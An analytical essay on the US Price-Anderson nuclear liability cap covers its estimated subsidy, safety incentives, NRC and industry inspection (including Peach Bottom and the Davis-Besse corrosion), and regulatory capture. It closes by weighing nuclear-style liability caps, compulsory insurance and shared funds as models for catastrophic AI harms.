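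Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on the paper of the same name, found a mistake. Dubin and Rothwell had read the insurance policy as covering only accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. In fact, the insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The corrected curve has to satisfy two conditions:

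- The expected damage from accidents below $160 million, plus $160 million times the chance of a larger accident, equals $280,000 a year.
- The chance of an accident doing at least $10 billion of damage equals 8 in 10 million a year.

Under the correct reading, the same premium covers more kinds of accidents, so each kind must be less likely than Dubin and Rothwell inferred. This lowers the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million a year for the period before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million a year for the period after them.

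The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its 2008 study of nuclear power, used engineering studies instead of insurance prices to estimate the subsidy. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and estimates of injuries and property damage from a model of an accident near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. Even ten times that amount would add only 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

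The table compares these estimates with the range the Union of Concerned Scientists adopted. The conversions between dollars and cents assume a 1,000-megawatt reactor that produces 90 percent of its maximum output, and the dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Estimate | Cap at the time | Subsidy per reactor-year | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $560 million | $60 million | 0.76 |
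| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | about $7 billion | $22 million | 0.28 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, before 1988 | $560 million | $13.3 million | 0.17 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, after 1988 | about $7 billion | $2.3 million | 0.03 |
| Congressional Budget Office | about $10 billion | $0.6 million | 0.01 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | about $12.7 billion | $8 million to $197 million | 0.1 to 2.5 |

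The height of the cap and the misread policy explain some of the differences, but insurers and engineers also seem to disagree about the risk. Dubin and Rothwell calculated in 1987 that the average premium implied a 0.9 percent yearly chance of a severe release, thirty times the NRC's figure for an average plant. The insurers may have thought the risk was higher than the NRC did, or they may have charged a lot for administration. In 1983 they also refunded 37 percent of the premiums they had collected in 1973.

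Estimates of the subsidy disagree most over the worst case, where there is the least evidence. Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated the subsidy for a Canadian reactor under ten combinations of worst-case damage and probability, and their results ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year. Increasing the worst-case damage from $1 billion to $100 billion raised the subsidy at least 150-fold, but making the worst case ten times more likely usually raised it by less than 30 percent.

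That pattern is suspicious because a one-in-a-million yearly chance of $100 billion in damage adds only $100,000 a year to the expected loss. The published figure for that scenario is about C$115 million, so nearly all of it must come from other parts of the fitted curve. The American estimate has the same problem. A $10 billion accident with a yearly chance of 8 in 10 million adds only $8,000. To reach a subsidy of $2.3 million, the curve must include either much more frequent accidents just below $10 billion or a few that do trillions of dollars of damage.

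The Congressional Budget Office's published numbers are also inconsistent. A $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years has an expected cost of $15,000 a year, not the published $600,000. For the expected cost to be $600,000, the accident would have to happen about once every 830,000 years. That is close to the chapter's upper limit of once in a million years for a fire killing more than 1,000 people, so the probability may be a misprint. The office warned that its estimate was not precise and was meant to test how sensitive electricity costs were to the cap.

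Anthony Heyes, who helped produce the lower academic estimate, wrote in Regulation (2002) that the published estimates, including his own, were unreliable at best because they assume that someone at an insurance company knows the true risks. He described the real situation as "symmetric ignorance". His guess was 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is entirely above his corrected calculation.

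Heyes also wrote that his work with Liston-Heyes implied a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about a hundred times too high for the United States, where $2.3 million a year comes to 0.03 cents. The figure looks more like their Canadian results for a $100 billion worst case, which were 2.8 and 3.6 Canadian cents. The Union of Concerned Scientists took the top of its range from the same article, so no calculation for the United States supports its upper figure of 2.5 cents. The group called the values indicative and asked for better research. It also cited a French study that estimated the subsidy in France at no more than €3.3 million per reactor per year, well below 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.

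The cap's possible effect on safety depends on which estimate is used. The corrected figure of $2.3 million implies expected uncovered damage of about $1.6 million per reactor per year, after removing the insurer's costs. A measure that halved the chance of every accident above the cap would then prevent about $0.8 million of uncovered damage a year. The same measure would prevent $0.3 million on the Congressional Budget Office's figure and tens of millions at 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The published estimates are not enough to determine which of these is right.

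### A subsidy or a guarantee?

Some defenders of the Act say it provides no subsidy, because the government has never paid a claim above the industry's share. Rothwell (2002), in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?*, concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy", although twelve years earlier he had helped produce the highest academic estimate of the subsidy. The two positions are compatible if "direct" means a cash payment. Heyes compared the cap to the government offering to pay for his car insurance, which would help him financially whether or not he crashed.

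Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, accepts the $2.3 million estimate but argues that this is too small to matter compared with a plant's yearly revenue of around $700 million. If so, it is odd that the industry has fought for decades to keep the cap. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that the cap's main value may be cheaper financing, because lenders and shareholders dislike even a remote chance of losing everything. An estimate of average losses would not include that benefit.

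Rothwell's better argument is that the Price-Anderson Act can get victims more money. Without the Act, a company would buy whatever insurance it could and pay further claims from its own assets until it went bankrupt. Many nuclear companies were worth less in 2002 than the liability cap. In the worked example, victims of the $100 billion accident could collect at most $10 billion from the uncapped company, and probably much less once it had lost its plant and other creditors had made their claims. Under the Act, they would share about $16.3 billion. Even so, the Act can leave the operator with less to lose.

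This comparison also shows a limit of the subsidy estimates, which measure the cap against full insurance. A company without a cap would not necessarily buy $100 billion of insurance, and insurers might not sell it. The estimates describe the damage that operators leave to others, not what operators would pay if Congress repealed the Act. Heyes and Liston-Heyes acknowledged that they had ignored whether the extra insurance would be available.

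According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters also say that the Act provides money faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would. In *Duke Power*, Burger accepted the assured fund, together with Congress's commitment to act further after a disaster, as a fair substitute for the right to sue without limit. But the fund is worth less than its face value, because owners pay into it over several years. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that $12.7 billion of cover would be worth about $8.5 billion on the day of an accident, using 2010 amounts and a 12 percent discount rate. Some owners might also fail to pay.

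Bradford accepted the argument for pooled insurance but not for the cap. He proposed keeping the retrospective premiums and collecting them every year until victims had received everything they were owed. At today's limit of about $2.35 billion a year for the whole industry, a $90 billion accident would take about 38 years to pay off, even without interest. Victims would wait a long time unless the government advanced the money, but the industry would eventually cover the loss.

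His proposal shows that the compensation defense supports the shared fund much more than the limit on it. The remaining argument for a limit is that companies might refuse to build reactors if they could owe unlimited amounts for other companies' accidents. Congress found that convincing in 1957, when the industry was new. Bradford thought the argument no longer held by 2002. Regulators were already relaxing some safety rules on the grounds that nuclear technology was mature, and he argued that a technology mature enough for less oversight no longer needed protection from liability.

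A fair comparison would also count the unpaid costs of other fuels. In most of their Canadian scenarios, Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated the uncovered accident risk at less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3.5 cents for the environmental damage from coal plants with pollution controls. Making only nuclear companies pay in full could shift electricity production to more harmful sources, which is a reason to be cautious about repealing the cap by itself. But the damage from other fuels does not make nuclear operators any more careful.

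### What is known about actual safety

Heyes found "little or no hard empirical results" on whether the cap discouraged safe operation. The American record is hard to study because all commercial reactors have had similar protection since the first ones opened. Congress raised the cap about tenfold in 1988, but for all large reactors at once and while companies were still making other changes after Three Mile Island. Under the model, any effect would also be too small to notice. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, raising the maximum premium from $5 million to $66 million increases the value of halving that risk from $2,500 a year to $33,000.

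In a separate study of real plants, Dubin and Rothwell found that utilities whose reactors had more long shutdowns from equipment failures and operator errors installed the new control-room displays sooner. They took this as support for their model, in which a higher chance of an accident makes early installation more worthwhile. But the NRC was setting a separate schedule for each plant and may have pushed those with more shutdowns to move faster. The study also did not compare plants under different liability rules.

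The most direct testimony came from an unsuccessful 1990s lawsuit against Canada's liability cap. The challengers, including the City of Toronto, called the economist Ralph Winter as a witness. He cited an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro as evidence that the company had choices about safety even under regulation and looked for cheaper alternatives to extra safety spending. Winter was confident that limited liability made accidents more likely but said that nobody could estimate precisely by how much.

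In August 1997 Ontario Hydro decided to shut down seven reactors after a report criticized its management and training and called safety only "minimally acceptable". Canadian law at the time limited an operator's liability to C$75 million, far below the American cap. The theory of moral hazard would predict such failings, but one badly managed company is weak evidence for it. American companies have also run plants badly, and Ontario Hydro's lack of competitors in its province may also explain its poor performance.

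The theoretical case is still worth taking seriously. Heyes argued that an operator would have some freedom to cut corners unless the NRC controlled the plant so tightly that it was effectively running it. Because liability does so little to deter corner-cutting, preventing it falls mainly to the regulator, and Heyes was skeptical about relying on regulators. In the worked example, society would want the operator to halve the risk five times, but with its liability capped, the operator would choose to do so only once. The NRC would have to require the other four halvings and check that the operator had made them.

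## Did inspection make reactors safer?

By most available measures, American reactors became much safer in the decade after Three Mile Island. The NRC put resident inspectors at every plant in those years, but companies were also retraining their operators, installing new safety equipment and starting to inspect each other. The overall trends don't show how much each change helped, so individual cases are more informative. In 1987 the NRC discovered operators asleep in a control room. But for at least four years before 2002, it overlooked acid eating through the steel lid of another reactor, even though the resident inspectors knew about the symptoms.

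### Inspectors from the industry and its insurers

After an accident at one plant, every reactor owner can lose money and public trust. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates how companies run their plants, accredits their training and circulates lessons from serious mishaps. INPO cannot fine a company or shut down a reactor, so it depends on advice and peer pressure.

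Trout cites Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), a study of nuclear safety since Three Mile Island, as evidence that INPO is very effective. Rees describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO normally keeps its ratings private, which may encourage plant staff to speak openly but prevents outsiders from checking its judgment. The utility's case is weak evidence that self-regulation works on its own, because the company also had to worry about how the NRC would respond.

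Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, strengthens INPO's position by requiring its members to belong to INPO. In 1981 NEIL covered the cost of replacement electricity when an accident kept a reactor shut for more than six months. After heavy losses it could charge members up to five times their usual yearly premium, so each member had a financial stake in how the others ran their plants.

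American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the liability policies, sends its own engineers to plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the inspections determine an "Engineering Rating Factor" that can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. The factor correlates with NRC reports and with INPO's safety index, which suggests that the insurers can tell good plants from bad ones. But NRC inspection reports are public, so the insurers may have gotten some of their information from those reports.

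The surcharges are small compared with the other costs of running a reactor. In 1987, the worst plants could pay $400,000 a year more in premiums than the best, enough to buy about seven hours of replacement electricity at the price Dubin and Rothwell assumed. A 1981 study of a proposed insurance pool for dismantling damaged reactors found that liability premiums varied mainly with a reactor's size and the people and property nearby, neither of which operators can easily change.

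The insurers' potential losses were also limited. The same study calculated that in 1980 the worst possible accident would have cost them $460 million, including damage to the plant, and that foreign reinsurers would have paid half. The other half equaled about 4 percent of the annual profits of a group of large American insurers. Refusing to insure a plant would be a much stronger threat than a surcharge, because the owner would have to find another way to meet its license condition.

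| | NRC | INPO | American Nuclear Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Residents at every plant, plus visiting specialists | Visiting evaluators | Visiting engineers |
| Main concern | Public safety and compliance with the license | Good operating practice | The chance and size of insured losses |
| Usual response to a problem | A required correction, sometimes with extra inspection | Private criticism and advice | Recommendations, sometimes with a surcharge |
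| Strongest measure | An order to shut down | Warning the company's board and the NRC | Refusing to insure |

### Fewer serious mishaps after the 1970s

In 1991 the NRC's chairman asked the staff how the chance of a core melt had changed since the 1970s. Taylor (1992) replied for the staff in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, using an analysis of accident precursors. For each precursor between 1969 and 1990, except in 1982 and 1983, analysts had estimated the chance that it would have led to core damage. An equipment failure with a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so counted as 0.01. The analysts added the estimates for each year and divided the total by the number of reactor-years.

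The totals fell substantially after the 1970s, when a few events had dominated them. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant accounted for 93 percent of the 1975 total, and a loss of backup cooling water at Rancho Seco accounted for 86 percent of the 1978 total. Almost all of the 1979 total of 1.05 came from Three Mile Island, where the core was actually damaged, and nothing comparable happened in the 1980s.

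A decline that depends on a few rare events could be partly due to luck. Precursors with less than a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage showed no clear decline, although changes in reporting rules make the counts hard to compare over time. The number of reactors was also growing, so a constant yearly total would still mean fewer of these precursors per reactor.

Taylor had better evidence about scrams, or rapid shutdowns. In 1984 an industry committee set a goal of no more than three unplanned automatic scrams per reactor in 1985. INPO tracked the scrams, analyzed their causes and recommended changes. By 1990 the average had fallen to about 1.6. This improvement is easier to credit to INPO and the companies than to resident inspectors, because the industry set the target and organized the work.

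The NRC can claim more credit for the new equipment it required after Three Mile Island. Taylor reported that changes to the auxiliary feedwater system, the backup water supply that failed at Three Mile Island, had made it 5 to 100 times more reliable. The NRC also required more realistic operator training, along with the new displays and emergency procedures. Resident inspectors could check that companies had made these changes, but the changes would have helped even if visiting inspectors had checked them.

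Taylor considered closer oversight "a major reason" for the absence of severe precursors, but conceded that the separate contributions of the NRC, INPO and individual utilities "cannot be measured". He was reporting on his own agency, and the oversight he described was mainly team inspections, performance reviews and a watch list of poorly run plants. He did not separately estimate the effect of resident inspectors.

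Extra inspection cannot explain the improvements since 2000 that the NRC cited to justify its 2026 cuts, because planned inspection hours per site fell slightly over that period. Steady inspection may still have helped to sustain the improvements.

### What inspection findings can show

GAO counted 12,170 safety violations that NRC inspectors found at nuclear plants between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, or about 2,000 a year. The count does not show how many of these the companies would have found themselves, or how many accidents were prevented by correcting them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clear Rules for Closing Nuclear Plants Urged*, congressional auditors reported in 1987 that the NRC let violations continue for so long that accidents sometimes forced companies to shut plants down.

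A statistical study can try to distinguish plants that break more rules from inspectors who notice more violations. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to model how often plants broke the rules. The models allowed for violations that inspectors missed and for violations that lasted from one inspection to the next. If one inspector consistently reports more violations than others at similar plants, such a model can attribute the difference to that inspector's higher detection rate. The study also examined how undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, the more serious safety events at plants.

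This approach deals with the ambiguity in violation counts that troubled the GAO in 1979. But comparing inspectors cannot show how a plant would have performed without a resident inspector.

The best chance to measure whether resident inspectors made reactors safer was between 1978 and 1981, when some plants had them and others did not yet. But a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because the NRC did not choose the first plants at random and companies were making other safety changes during the same years. Every operating American plant has had a resident inspector since then, which leaves no plants without one for comparison.

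### Asleep at Peach Bottom

In 1987 the NRC found control-room staff sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a problem the company had failed to stop, and ordered the plant to shut down. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), this was the only time in the NRC's first 28 years that it had ordered an operating power plant to shut down.

The GAO credits the discovery to the agency as a whole, so the case supports government inspection more than it supports resident inspectors in particular. Still, regular access to a control room should reveal this kind of problem. Recognizing the danger of a sleeping operator takes no special training, and a company is unlikely to record it in its paperwork.

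### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The problem at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, was much harder to recognize. The reactor's lid, called the vessel head, was a steel cap about 6 inches thick with 69 tubes passing through it. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode this kind of steel. Some of the tubes cracked and let the acid leak onto the head.

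In March 2002 workers for the owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple while repairing a cracked tube. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes the discovery as a matter of chance. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

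An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. GAO found that the agency had known about several warning signs during that time:

| Warning sign | What happened | Why the NRC did not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leaks of cooling water | The rate rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute before mid-1998 to between 0.15 and 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute |
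| Boric acid in the air coolers | The company cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | The company had made cleaning a routine task |
| Rust and acid in the radiation monitors | Acid put the monitors out of action hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 | NRC reports treated the problem as a distraction for plant staff |
| Rust-colored acid on the vessel head | The company photographed it during refueling in 2000 | The inspectors expected the company to clean it off |

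A leaking valve partly hid the first symptom, which was unexplained leakage. The leakage rose as high as 0.8 gallons a minute in mid-1998, and the company traced much of it to the valve. After the valve was repaired in 1999, the remaining leak was still at least two and a half times the plant's old rate. An inspector would have seen a problem by comparing the leak with the plant's own history, but it was within the legal limit.

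A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs of the head to one of the two resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember them but had no reason to doubt the official, and told the GAO that the photographs would not have seemed significant at the time. The other inspector thought it quite possible that he had read the report, but said he would have trusted the company's plan to clean the head before restarting the reactor. The company recorded the cleaning as done, but workers had left some of the acid in place because managers wanted to restart on schedule.

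The residents told the regional office about conditions at the plant, but the office did not send more inspectors or ask for a closer look. The regional official supervising the inspection of the head in 2000 said he had not known about the acid in the coolers and monitors. The inspector overseeing the plant's work on the head did not know about the NRC's warnings on boric acid. Specialists at headquarters might have understood the signs, but nobody gave them all the information.

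Those warnings went back many years. In 1987 two other plants found serious corrosion on their vessel heads, and an industry study later concluded that concentrated acid could eat away up to 4 inches of steel a year, enough to get through a 6-inch head in 18 months. In 1988 the NRC asked companies to set up programs to control the corrosion. It reviewed the Davis-Besse program in 1990 and found it acceptable. In 1999 the agency took enforcement action because weaknesses in the program had led to faulty repairs elsewhere in the plant.

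The NRC's regional office had problem plants to watch and unfilled inspection jobs, so it paid less attention to FirstEnergy, whose record it considered good. The post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year beginning in June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. When the NRC introduced its color-coded ratings in 2000, it also told inspectors to leave minor issues out of their reports. The leak was below the limit, so inspectors stopped reporting it, and the plant received only green ratings until workers found the hole.

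More inspection hours might have helped, but the GAO doubted that filling the vacant jobs would have been enough. A plant produced several hundred problem reports a month, and inspectors followed up the ones that seemed most important. The resident inspectors had access to the evidence and knew about the leaks. They needed training in what boric acid could do, or a quick way to show the evidence to someone with that training.

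The case also weakens the argument that the prospect of losing money makes an owner careful enough. The shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, nearly four times what the owner of one reactor can now owe in retrospective premiums. Yet, mainly to save money, the company had for more than a decade put off a change that would have made the head easier to inspect.

### The decision to let the reactor keep running

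In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several of its tubes. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes, which required a shutdown, by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to delay the inspection of its Davis-Besse plant until it refueled the reactor at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by December but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

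The NRC suspected cracks when it agreed to wait, but nobody there knew about the hole. Workers later found as many cracks as the staff had predicted. The GAO's consultants concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting. Even the NRC's own estimate was above the level it generally accepted.

The NRC later calculated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from February 16, 2002, though it warned that the estimate was very uncertain. By that estimate, the delay of about six weeks used up between a tenth and two-fifths of the time remaining at the end of December.

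An NRC task force then made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required more thorough inspections of vessel heads and trained its inspectors to recognize the danger. The GAO thought these steps made the same kind of corrosion unlikely, but not other kinds of slow decline. The GAO wanted the NRC to look for early signs that a company was becoming careless. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in managing the plants. It also said that it had to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information.

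### Did the insurers know better?

Some advocates of regulation by insurance argue that insurers judged nuclear risk more accurately than the government did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Taylor's 1992 review of actual events as proof, but the review does not support the claim. The article also cites the 1981 study of a proposed insurance pool, which inferred from existing premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000.

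The 1981 study worked backward from the price of insurance:

Yearly chance of a large accident = (premium × share needed for large accidents × share left after expenses) ÷ average cost of a large accident

The average liability premium was $380,000 a year. The study assumed that 70 percent of the premium was available to pay losses, that large accidents accounted for 99 percent of losses, and that a large accident would cost the insurers $73 million to $93 million. These figures imply an annual chance of a large accident of between 1 in 280 and 1 in 350. After allowing for interest and refunds and comparing the result with property insurance, the study estimated the chance at about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

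The two figures describe different events. The insurers priced accidents that would either cost them at least $25 million in liability claims or wreck a plant, and such accidents need not involve a core melt. The Reactor Safety Study made its estimate for core melts, and predicted that most of them would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. According to the 1981 study, the estimates were not necessarily inconsistent.

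A more serious objection is that these 1981 premiums were set after Three Mile Island. Large American reactors had by then run for 416 reactor-years with one such accident. The study also used Three Mile Island to estimate the cost of a large accident. The estimate of 1 in 400 may therefore reflect only insurers' knowledge of the accident, and it is not evidence that they predicted it.

Taylor gave no overall accident frequency and warned that the absolute level of risk was very uncertain. His yearly totals for the whole industry from 1984 to 1990 were no higher than about 0.022. With roughly a hundred reactors, that works out to at most about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, which is a tenth of the insurers' figure and five times the government's.

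An earlier study of accident precursors from 1969 to 1979, which the NRC circulated in August 1982, fits the claim better. It put the chance of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 590 to 1 in 220. But Three Mile Island was one of the three main events behind that range, so the study does not independently confirm the insurers' figure. The NRC released the study as a progress report and expected some conclusions to change.

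According to the NRC (1983), INPO replied that the estimate was thirty times too high, which would reduce it to between 1 in 17,600 and 1 in 6,700. INPO had added the reactor-years up to 1982 but not the precursors from the same period, and had counted the expected benefit of repairs made after past accidents. Both choices lowered the result, and INPO's members had an obvious interest in a low estimate.

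No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. If each reactor had a 1 in 400 chance of a large accident every year, the insurers' figure, about a hundred reactors running for 45 years would have had about eleven. Either that figure was too high or reactors became much safer after 1981. If they became safer, the figure may have been about right for the 1970s, but it is still little evidence of whether insurers can judge a new danger before the first accident.

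### Evidence of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favor the industry it oversees over the public it is supposed to protect. Resident inspectors seem especially vulnerable because they work beside the people they inspect, which is why the NRC limits how long they can stay at one plant. But most of the evidence of capture at the NRC concerns managers and senior officials.

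*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, a campaign group that investigates government misconduct, collected examples of the NRC deferring to industry in the 1980s and early 1990s. It quotes an NRC official complaining in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". It also reports that managers accepted all 25,000 of the industry's opinions on new technical specifications despite objections from their own staff. POGO chose these examples to make a case, so they do not show how common such behavior was.

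POGO's strongest evidence is a 1993 report by the NRC's inspector general, the agency's internal investigator, in which inspectors said they had been discouraged from finding violations. If so, the pressure came from more than friendships at the plant, and moving inspectors more often would not have removed it.

The inspector general also investigated the decision to let Davis-Besse keep running. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the inspector general found that NRC staff had let the shutdown be delayed largely because they worried about what it would cost FirstEnergy. The company had warned that closing early could be expensive and might cause power shortages in Ohio. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002) reported that the inspector general thought officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown.

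Writing as the agency's chairman, Meserve (2003) said in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the commissioners unanimously considered one of the five findings partly correct and the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The commissioners were defending their own agency, but the inspector general's conclusion also depended on judging why officials acted as they did.

The NRC's records were so poor that GAO could not determine why the agency had let the reactor keep running. NRC staff had at first decided that the plant failed several safety tests, and the agency did not explain its decision for more than a year. Officials may have given too much weight to the company's finances, or they may have trusted a bad risk estimate. Both explanations fit the known facts, and both concern officials who worked far from the plant.

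The resident inspectors seem to have failed for a different reason. According to the GAO, they did not understand what the rust and acid meant, and they trusted a company with a good reputation. Long contact with the plant may have made them more trusting, but officials at the regional office and headquarters thought just as highly of FirstEnergy. Replacing the residents with equally untrained newcomers would probably not have exposed the corrosion, and it would have removed the people most likely to remember how little the reactor used to leak.

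The GAO recommended written rules for deciding when a plant must shut down. The NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient, although its staff had made the Davis-Besse decision with guidance meant for license changes. Under specific rules, officials would have had to record which safety requirement they were setting aside and why, though they could still have favored a company.

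## Would a nuclear-style liability cap fit harms from AI?

Compulsory insurance and a shared industry fund would probably suit AI better than a liability cap. Together they could pay for a disaster costing billions of dollars, as the nuclear scheme would after a reactor accident. But a cap could excuse the largest AI developers from damages they could afford, since they have far more money than most reactor owners. The worst harms people fear from AI would also exceed any likely cap by so much that victims would recover only a small share of their losses.

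### What the proposals borrow

Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent borrows the most from nuclear law. Its proposed rules would apply after a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer of the model and would not have to prove carelessness. The developer could still argue that a victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it, as nuclear companies can after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The law would require the developer to carry insurance and would cap its liability at an illustrative $200 billion.

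One reason to make insurance compulsory is that the companies moving fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. Even an optimistic founder would have to pay a yearly premium, set by an insurer, to cover a loss that is distant and disputed.

A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), deals with disasters too large for insurers to cover. It would require developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation to buy an indemnity from the government and pay a fee for each training run. The original nuclear indemnity fees depended only on a reactor's power, so running a plant more carefully did not lower them. Trout wants the AI fees to depend on risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers.

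The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer, and experts earn more for answers that prove more common than predicted. If the experts predict that 10 percent of the group will put the risk at 1 in 1,000, and 20 percent do, the government would pay that 20 percent a bonus. In theory, experts then do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to do the same. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

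Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, through a matching formula that favors projects with many backers. In the standard version, the government would add $20 million if five developers gave $1 million each to a project, but nothing if one developer gave $5 million alone. The formula addresses the problem that safety research benefits everyone, including companies that did not pay for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who strongly supports AI liability, concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone does not solve this problem.

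Trout's 2025 article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a more limited law. It would require a few frontier developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance, covering only specified catastrophes. They could not buy it from a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because a captive would have little reason to challenge its owner. Trout hopes developers would form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover through a pool.

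The article compares this forced pool to the origins of American Nuclear Insurers. The comparison is loose because private insurers had offered $60 million per reactor before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, but finished the research before joining.

In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Henson (2025) proposes a scheme similar to Price-Anderson for harms that are hard to price, in fields such as health care and self-driving cars. But medical errors and car crashes are usually separate, limited losses, which ordinary insurers handle well once they have enough claims to study. Price-Anderson was written for rare disasters, so it is a less natural model for them.

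Broad strict liability would also make many customers pay twice to insure the same injuries, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld posted on LexBlog. Many injured people already have health insurance, and customers would also pay for the companies' liability insurance through higher prices. The extra cost could exceed the benefit of any added safety. A law limited to catastrophes would duplicate much less coverage.

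*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) comes closest to the retrospective premium. Under its proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model state bill from July 2026, rejects the nuclear bargain except for strict liability. Developers would owe the full damages for a catastrophe, and the bill does not require them to carry insurance.

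| Proposal | What it takes from nuclear law | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trout, on insurable disasters | Strict liability, channeling, a cap and compulsory insurance | Victims could sue only the developer |
| Trout, on uninsurable disasters | A government indemnity | Fees would depend on estimated risk |
| *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* | A required layer of insurance | It would cover only catastrophes |
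| Henson | Government-backed insurance | It would reach fields such as health care |
| Friedman | Payments by the rest of the industry | Riskier companies would pay more |
| Future of Life Institute | Strict liability | No cap and no required insurance |

### What a shared fund would cost

The nuclear industry can promise a large sum because it splits the bill among many reactors. The 95 reactors in the scheme would owe about $15 billion in retrospective premiums, or $158 million each. The frontier AI industry has perhaps five to ten companies, so each would owe much more to raise the same amount.

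| Size of fund | Each of 95 reactors | Each of 10 developers | Each of 5 developers | Each of 4, if the fifth cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $158 million | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $3.75 billion |
| $200 billion | $2.1 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |

A $3 billion share looks manageable for a large technology company, but a $40 billion share could ruin a smaller developer, which would increase the bill for the others. Paying in installments would help companies more than victims. Reactor owners pay at most about 16 percent of their maximum premium in a year. At that rate, each of five developers would pay about $6.3 billion a year for a little over six years. Victims of a $200 billion disaster would have only about $31 billion from the fund in the first year.

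One advantage of a small pool is that each member has more to gain financially from preventing its own accidents. When 95 reactors share the premiums equally, the owner at fault pays about 1 percent of the total. With five developers, the one at fault would pay 20 percent. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an accident that used up the $200 billion fund, halving that chance would save it $20 million a year on average. A reactor owner would save only $79,000 by halving the same chance of exhausting the nuclear fund.

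Friedman would make the company at fault pay even more. In the basic version of the proposal, its rivals owe nothing until that company has run out of money. Suppose it can pay $60 billion toward a $200 billion disaster. Its four rivals would owe the remaining $140 billion, or $35 billion each if they split it equally. If they split it by risk, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would owe $56 billion, $42 billion, $28 billion and $14 billion.

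Friedman's formula might not measure risk well, though. It could use a developer's computing power, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in its models, and its AI revenue, which mostly measure size. A company that doubled its safety testing but stayed the same size would owe as much as before. Trout finds the same fault in the old nuclear fees.

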